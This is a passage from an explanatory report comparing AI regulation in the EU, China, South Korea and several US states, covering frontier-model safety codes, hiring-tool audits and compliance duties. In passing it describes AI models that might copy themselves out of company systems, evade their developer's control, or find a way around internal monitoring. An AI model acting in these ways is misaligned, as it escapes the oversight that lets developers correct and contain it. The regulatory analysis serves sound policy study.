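The company must add a safety margin. If the model succeeds in 45% of attempts on the well-defended network, the company would struggle to justify treating it as tier 2, because better tools could raise the success rate above 50% soon after release. Under the Code, the company may proceed only if it determines that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

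But the Code lets each company set its own limits. Another company could start its third tier at 80% and release the same model with fewer safeguards. If it could justify that choice, both companies would have followed the procedure.

### Safeguards, security and the model report

Safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse some requests, blocking dangerous answers, and giving access only to vetted users at first. They have to withstand attempts to get around them with clever prompts or further training. This is especially hard for an open model, since the developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

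Security is a separate commitment because a thief who copies the parameters can run the model without its safeguards. The company must protect the parameters against insiders and against outside groups about as capable as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must plan for a national intelligence service, which could do much more, only if it should expect an attack from one. Among other measures, the company keeps a register of every copy of the parameters, encrypts them, and limits who can reach them. It also isolates the model, because the Code treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat.

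The Code ties the level of protection to what a model can do, which addresses much of the risk of a dangerous model being stolen before release. A company need not protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This seems reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

All of this goes into a model report, which the company must send to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It also describes its evaluations and includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one, so that officials can see more than a score. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months unless little has changed.

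The AI Office does not approve the report before release. It may let a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if the company first provides a shorter one justifying its decision to proceed. A company needs to publish a summary of its framework and report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive details.

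### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign.

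The Code is voluntary but the duties in the AI Act are not, so Meta must still comply with Article 53 and, for any model with systemic risk, Article 55. Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies. A signatory can point to the Code, and the AI Office will mostly check whether it follows the Code. A company that has not signed must report its measures and explain why they are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code line by line. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

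Signing the Code doesn't give a company a "presumption of conformity", the legal advantage a manufacturer gets from following a harmonised standard. The AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law, although the European Commission may reduce a fine if the company kept its commitments. A company can withdraw at any time, and if the EU updates the Code, signatories can choose whether to sign the new version. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years.

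These terms give companies a reason to sign the Code but do not require them to. They also limit how demanding the Code can become, because a company that dislikes a stricter version can decline to sign and defend its own methods. That company would then face closer supervision by the AI Office, whose enforcement powers over models began in August 2026.

### Who checks the company's work?

Under the Code, a company must test its model itself and also have independent outside evaluators test it. An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, good information security, and no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company must give the evaluator adequate access, information, time and computing power. After release, it must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, and it may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. The company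 can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

One of the two exceptions to testing by outsiders applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company may then continue without one but must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception responds to a shortage of qualified evaluators. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. But the exception also gives companies little reason to make the job attractive to evaluators.

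The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. This avoids repeated work on small updates. The weakness is that the reference model can be one released before the Code existed, which may never have had an outside evaluation. For such a model, the company needs only enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

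Article 37 of the DSA, the EU's law on online platforms, requires each of the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its DSA duties, including the duty to assess systemic risks, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to explain how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and no auditor may serve the same company for more than ten years in a row.

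New York City has required a third kind of check since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year.

| | Code of Practice | DSA | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | A model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards | A platform's compliance with its legal duties | A hiring tool's results by sex and race |
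| When | Before release, with further access afterwards | At least once a year | Within a year before use |
| Who appoints the outsider | The model's provider | The platform | The employer |
| Who sees the result | The AI Office; evaluators may also publish | The public, with some details removed | The public, in summary |

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), a study of bias in language models, notes that American and European laws require audits but often don't make clear what auditing an AI system means. This matters for OpenAI, which will soon need both an audit under the DSA and an outside evaluation under the Code. The auditor might find that OpenAI assessed the risks of ChatGPT's search function exactly as the law requires, while the evaluator might find that the underlying model can write working attack software. Both findings could be correct, so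 neither check can replace the other.

### What happened in New York

New York's Local Law 144 has been in force long enough for researchers to study its effects. It requires employers to publish an "impact ratio" for each group their selection tool assesses. An auditor calculates the ratio by dividing the share of the group that the tool selects by the share for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum, but US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and a lower figure suggests that discrimination may need investigating.

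The test is narrow. A tool that chose applicants at random would be useless for finding good staff, but it would get ratios close to 1 and pass easily. A tool that rejected everyone over fifty could also pass, because the audit does not have to cover age. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that, beyond the required calculations, the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

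Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the public audits they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. The reports covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue.

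The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have emailed the notices to applicants. The law also applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates much the same weakness.

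When a company decides for itself whether a law applies and need not tell anyone, outsiders cannot distinguish an exempt company from one that is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 has good reason to keep its audit private, because publishing it could lead to a discrimination case that costs far more than the fines of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

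The city did little to investigate. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of the city's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department.

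The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It may now have more capacity to act on them. In its November alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects the department to enforce more aggressively generally, since it has a new commissioner, more money and more staff.

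The Code of Practice avoids some of New York's problems. A compute threshold settles most questions about which models the Code covers, and the AI Office receives the reports directly instead of searching company websites for them. With perhaps 15 companies to supervise, officials could read every report closely. But they would still have to notice what is wrong with a report, and the city's reviewers missed problems in documents much simpler than an evaluation of a model's ability to help make biological weapons.

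### Should companies set their own limits?

Critics object that the Code gives too much discretion to the companies it is meant to restrain. The provider defines its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests, chooses the outside evaluator and decides whether to release the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this much discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents in particular. Hacker and colleagues cite scholars who worry about "risk theatre", elaborate procedures that make a company look well controlled but leave the risks unclear.

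Money makes this worse, because a company that pays for its audit can hire someone else next year, and an auditor who wants repeat business may hesitate to deliver a damaging report. The DSA's ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove that pressure. The Code's ban on financial dependence is broader, but an evaluator also needs companies to give it access, and if it embarrasses one developer, the next might choose a competitor.

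The usual reply is that regulators don't know enough to prescribe the tests, because developers understand their models best, and that a test written into law could be too easy within a year. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves say that governments are struggling to provide the technical expertise and investment needed to supervise AI agents. On this view, a flexible code that companies help to improve is better than precise rules that measure the wrong thing.

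That is a good reason to let companies design many of the tests, but a weaker reason to let them set the limits. How much a public product may help a criminal with hacking is largely a political question, and governments already answer similar questions about drugs and aircraft. The AI Office could set a minimum standard for each of the four specified risks and leave companies free to propose better ways of measuring it. It could also choose the outside evaluators and charge providers for their work, so that evaluators would not depend on the companies for business.

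The shortage of expertise is also partly a matter of choice. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Code, the experts who led drafting of the safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people in total to implement the Act. They pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had recruited leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by hiring quickly and paying well above normal government salaries.

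## 2023 to 2026: China and South Korea

China has no general AI law like the EU's. Its regulators built their AI rules on three data laws, and a company that releases a chatbot deals with largely the same authority on AI and data. South Korea passed a general AI law and put the science ministry in charge of it, but left personal data to a separate privacy regulator.

### How China's AI rules grew out of its data laws

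According to the law firm Haynes Boone, three laws form the core of Chinese law on cyberspace and data. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 protects networks, the Data Security Law of 2021 covers data in general, and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), also of 2021, is China's nearest equivalent to the GDPR. Regulators then added rules for one technology at a time. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists rules on recommendation algorithms (in force from March 2022), deepfakes (January 2023), generative AI (August 2023) and labels for AI content (September 2025). Scholars drafted a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks China is unlikely to adopt it.

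The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) name the three data laws as their basis and depend on them for penalties. If those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. A provider that handles personal information also has the duties of a "personal information handler", roughly a controller under the GDPR. It must therefore answer people's requests to see, correct or delete their data.

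The Measures cover only services that generate content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a credit-scoring system that only a bank's loan officers use, or an unreleased model, even if that model is very good at hacking and could be stolen.

### Releasing a chatbot in China

Under Article 17 of the Measures, a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot based on a language model it trained must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define that phrase, but a chatbot that will discuss the news with anyone almost certainly qualifies.

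The company does the assessment itself. Under a 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, providers had to test their services against its requirements and submit the report when they filed. A national standard based on that document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, lists it as recommended, not mandatory. But the standard exists to support filing, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk.

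The company starts with its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a web forum, it checks a random sample for "illegal and unhealthy" content. If 60 of 1,000 sampled posts contain such content, the forum exceeds the 5% limit and the company may not use it at all. If only 40 do, the company may collect the posts, but it must then check another sample and filter everything before training.

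Under the Chinese standard, a company must keep records of where its data came from and may not collect pages that a website closes to automated programs through robots.txt. In the EU, by contrast, a robots.txt file is only one factor in a balancing test under the EDPB's draft guidelines. The Measures let a company use personal information with consent or on another legal basis, but the standard's wording appears to require consent every time, and separate consent for sensitive information.

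Taken literally, that would rule out most web pages that mention living people. The standard's translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft the standard.

The next step is to test what the model produces. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

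| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, useless answers |

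The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test applies to the model's answers before any filter has blocked or changed them.

Because the 90% is an overall figure, it can hide a serious weakness. If the company asked all 2,000 questions and the model failed only the 50 about one risk, it would still score 97.5%.

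Two more sets, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. It should refuse the questions in the first set and answer those in the second, which covers subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

The company then files through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's filed model only registers with the local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 had registered, according to the regulator's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026). Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations dated from September and October.

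Each service must display the name of the model it uses and the model's filing or registration number. This makes filing work much like a licence, since users and officials can see if a chatbot has no number. But the notice doesn't include the number of refusals, so it doesn't show how strict the regulator is.

The company must also label what the chatbot generates. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the labelling standard, unlike the safety standard, is mandatory. It requires both visible labels and hidden information in the file's metadata. If the company finds after release that the chatbot has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model to correct the problem and report it to the authorities. It must also repeat its safety assessment after important updates.

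### The amended Cybersecurity Law and frontier risks

China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes this as placing AI governance in a fundamental national security law. But the new Article 20 is mostly about state support. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the state will support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, and encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity.

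The higher fines in the same amendment may matter more to chatbot companies, because the Interim Measures apply this law's penalties. The maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its security duties rises from 100,000 yuan (about $14,300) to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. The maximum for operators of critical infrastructure rises from 1 million to 10 million yuan.

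None of this requires a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. Instructions for a weapon might count as content that endangers national security, but the 31 risks are mainly about what a chatbot says to ordinary users. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and the authorities revised in 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance. Unlike Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, it doesn't require developers to run tests or submit reports.

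### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed its AI law, usually called the AI Basic Act in English, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. A CSET translation calls it South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Much of the law promotes the AI industry. An amendment in force since July 2026 also promotes it by having public bodies consider AI products first when they buy, according to the Korean news report *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (이데일리, 2026).

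The Act bans no uses of AI. Its main category, "high-impact AI", covers systems that both could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in a listed area, such as energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, hiring, lending or the assessment of schoolchildren. The bank's credit-scoring system would probably qualify, as it does under the EU's list of high-risk uses.

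A company must check before launch whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. The Asia Business Daily reported that the draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to reply. If the system is high-impact, the company needs plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. It must also arrange human oversight and keep records of these measures.

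Impact assessments are voluntary in practice, since companies need only "endeavor" to carry them out. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that government agencies must give priority to high-impact products that have been assessed, which gives companies an incentive to do the assessments.

Companies must also tell users in advance when a service uses generative or high-impact AI, and label generated content. Separate safety duties apply to the largest models. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site, a model must meet three conditions before these duties apply:

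- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it uses state-of-the-art technology
- it could affect people's fundamental rights broadly and seriously

South Korea's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Llama 3.1 exceeds the EU threshold but would have needed about 2.6 times as much computation to reach South Korea's. Unlike in the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is not presumed to be subject to the duties.

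### Who the Korean law protects

The Act places most duties on "AI business operators", who develop AI or offer products based on it. Park argues that the ministry's later rules moved many professional users of AI out of this group and into the group the Act protects. For instance, if a vendor sells a hiring tool to an employer, the vendor owes its duties to the employer, who counts as the "user", while the job applicant is neither operator nor user. In Park's reading, only the impact assessment protects people like the applicant, and the vendor can skip it. He objects that AI affects people regardless of who is party to the contract.

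Park traces this to the ministry's history as a telecommunications regulator, used to protecting subscribers from network operators. In 2021 he advised the ministry against copying the EU, and he helped draft proposals to amend the Act, so he isn't a neutral observer. But his criticism is convincing, because an applicant, unlike an employer, can't negotiate with a vendor or choose another one. Although the law doesn't focus on applicants, risk management and human oversight may still help them. A presidential council has since told the ministry to revise the Act.

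Companies are also confused. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper, reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact. One complaint was that companies that label content with an invisible watermark must also tell users in words or speech, which removes much of the watermark's benefit. A bill in parliament would divide the labelling duties between model developers and those who build services on the models.

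The confusion has cost companies little so far, because the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least the first year. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium." After that, the maximum fine will be 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company without a risk management plan would normally face a fine only if it ignored an order to correct the problem.

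In February 2025, almost a year before the AI Basic Act took effect, the Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces South Korea's data protection law, suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of that law. Both laws have rules on representatives, and the AI Basic Act may require large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a local one. 이 (2026) writes in a lawyer's column, *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, that a company whose staff only use AI to summarise internal documents doesn't become an AI business operator for that reason, but still has to protect any personal data in them.

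### The three systems compared

| | EU | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties | A listed use, a regulated product, or a model's capabilities | Offering generative AI to the public | A significant effect in a listed area, generative AI, or a very large model that meets two further conditions |
| Who decides whether they apply | The provider first; national authorities or the European Commission can overrule it | The provider first; the internet regulator handles the filing | The company first; the science ministry confirms on request |
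| Whether one filing serves AI and data law | No, though an FRIA can reuse parts of a DPIA | Partly | No |

South Korea's confirmation procedure is worth copying. A Korean company that is unsure about its system can get an answer before launch, while an EU provider has to rely on its own judgement. But the procedure helps only if the ministry applies clear criteria. Sun Ji-won (선지원), a law professor quoted by 조, thinks "significant impact" can mean different things to different people and wants a binding definition.

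China comes closest to requiring a single filing. The assessment a chatbot company submits covers consent, privacy and the content of answers, so the regulator can examine them together. The company must still comply with the PIPL afterwards, for example when a user asks it to delete her data. The arrangement saves work, but the same officials check whether a chatbot protects its users' privacy and whether its answers harm the national image. In the EU, independent authorities enforce the GDPR, which is partly why a company may have to deal with one of them as well as an AI regulator.

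## From September 2025: frontier AI laws in the United States

The United States has neither a general AI law nor a general federal privacy law. Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical and financial records, and around 20 states have general privacy laws. California's law gives job applicants a right of access much like the GDPR's, but only against larger businesses. Most other state privacy laws exclude job applicants.

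American AI laws therefore often have no data law to build on. California and New York wrote separate laws for developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. For everyday decisions such as hiring, Colorado first tried something like the EU's high-risk tier, while California's privacy agency extended the state's existing privacy law.

### Who California's SB 53 covers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first frontier safety law in the country. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

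SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in South Korea's law. The full duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. A start-up with revenue of $40 million that trained such a model would have to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework. Revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is, though few small companies can afford to train one on this scale.

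The law is about "catastrophic risk", which the statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" of very serious harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
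- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

A model that autonomously shut down a power grid could easily meet this test. A credit-scoring system that wrongly rejected 100,000 people would not meet it, however much money they lost. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to 60 people in separate conversations would also fall outside it, because the harm would not come from a single incident. SB 53 leaves such cases to discrimination, consumer protection and liability law, and California is suing OpenAI over alleged harm from its AI.

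### What developers must publish, and who can check it

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. According to the official digest of the bill, on CalMatters, the framework must describe how the company uses national and international standards. It must also explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects unreleased parameters from theft. The company must follow the framework and review it every year.

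SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A small developer's report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and languages. Large developers must add more, including the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluators, so a company that used none can say so and still comply.

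Wilson Sonsini adds that large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. This partly fills the gap in older law for models that are dangerous before release. A developer might use an unreleased model to write its software for months, during which the model could find a way around the company's monitoring. The EU's model duties generally depend on the provider placing the model on the market.

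The company can remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, so readers may find it hard to tell whether it has kept its promises. Employees are better placed to know. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff in safety roles, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

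California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is less than half an hour's revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million. Like the EU's Code of Practice, SB 53 lets each company set its own limits, which is a weakness because a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one. OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53.

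### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some smaller models trained to match a larger one, if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced much of the text with language from California's SB 53 and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute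 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law covers the same models as SB 53.

New York's amended Act still differs from California's law by giving the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience inspecting companies than California's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disaster response. It could also update detailed requirements without waiting for the legislature.

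| | EU: models with systemic risk | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can add others | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| Who has the full duties | Every provider of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
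| Harm at issue | Harm to health, safety, rights or society with a significant effect on the EU market | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides |
| Outside evaluators | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose their role | Much the same as California |
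| Who sees the safety plan | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary | The public, with some details removed | The public, with some details removed |
| Whistleblowers | General EU whistleblower law | Specific protection | General state law |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

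All three laws require companies to report serious incidents, with different deadlines. A company that operates in all three places can reuse most of its work, because the framework it writes for the EU's Code of Practice covers much of what the two states require. The states also require public disclosure, which the EU mostly does not, but EU officials receive an unredacted document and have the power to ask for more.

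SB 53 and RAISE have a much narrower purpose than the EU's law. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts RAISE with most state AI laws and proposals, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The narrow definition of risk avoids the EU's long argument about whether discrimination can be a systemic risk. It also means that neither law helps a job applicant whom a hiring tool treats unfairly.

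### Colorado tries a high-risk tier and drops it

Colorado passed a law for that applicant in May 2024, the month before the EU adopted the AI Act. Colorado's act regulated "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made or substantially affected important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists their other duties, including risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the state's attorney general.

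Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the start from February to June 2026. xAI challenged the law in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a judge temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The attorney general had also said he would not enforce the law while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

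Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The law requires notice and documentation and gives consumers certain rights when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision.

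DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Hiring discrimination remains illegal under federal and state civil rights law, but the 2024 Act would have required companies to look for bias before anyone complained. Under the new law, an applicant may learn that a tool helped to reject her but not that it rejects women more often than men, because that pattern is visible only across many applicants.

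The new law also moves closer to privacy law. It covers tools that process personal data and produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Colorado's original law resembled the AI Act, but the new one is closer to Article 22 of the GDPR. Its threshold is lower than Article 22's because it can apply even when a person makes the decision, if a tool materially influences it.

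### California builds on its privacy law

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025. But the state's main rules on everyday automated decisions come from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's general privacy law and did not need a new AI statute to write them. The agency completed these rules in September 2025 and gave businesses until January 2027 to comply.

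The rules apply when a business uses technology to process personal information and to replace or substantially replace human judgement in a significant decision, such as whether to hire someone. The business must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its result, and in many cases let them opt out. It must also carry out a risk assessment similar to a DPIA.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the California rules specify what real human involvement requires. The person must know how to interpret the tool's output, review it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves whichever candidate the tool ranks first fails this test, so the rules apply. An employer can avoid the rules by training recruiters and giving them time to disagree with the software, which is roughly what the rules are meant to achieve.

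An employer may also refuse an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess job applicants and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. Employers therefore have a reason to test for bias, even though the rules contain no general duty to prevent it.

| | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a tool is covered | It makes, or is a substantial factor in, an important decision | It materially influences an important decision | It replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in an important decision |
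| General duty to prevent discrimination | Yes | No | No |
| Other main duties | Risk management, impact assessments, notices | Notices, documentation, consumer rights | Notices, explanations, some opt-outs, risk assessments |
| Compliance date | Never took effect | January 2027 | January 2027 |

A drawback of building on privacy law is that the old law's exceptions also apply to the new rules. The agency's rules list lending as a significant decision, but California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. The credit-scoring bank would therefore be mostly exempt from the California rules, even though it has duties under nearly every EU law discussed so far.

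Federal lending law fills part of that gap. It bars discrimination and entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. It also generally stops lenders from asking applicants for ordinary consumer loans about their race, so that lenders cannot use the answer to discriminate. The bank therefore has much the same difficulty testing for bias as a bank in the EU, but the cause is a rule against discrimination instead of a privacy law.

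### Washington's attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. Since 2025, President Donald Trump and many Republicans in Congress have wanted to preempt state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach the language to the annual defence bill, which passed without it.

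Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes it as directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order criticised Colorado's law by name. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but federal lawyers can ask a court to strike it down and agencies can try to withhold some funds from the state, so the order works mainly as a threat. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

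The most detailed attempt in Congress was the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, published in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. It would also replace SB 53, RAISE and a frontier safety law in Illinois with a federal version.

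That version resembles SB 53. It would apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, require a public framework, and define catastrophic risk by the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Its fines would be much higher, at up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, according to a document from Trahan's office.

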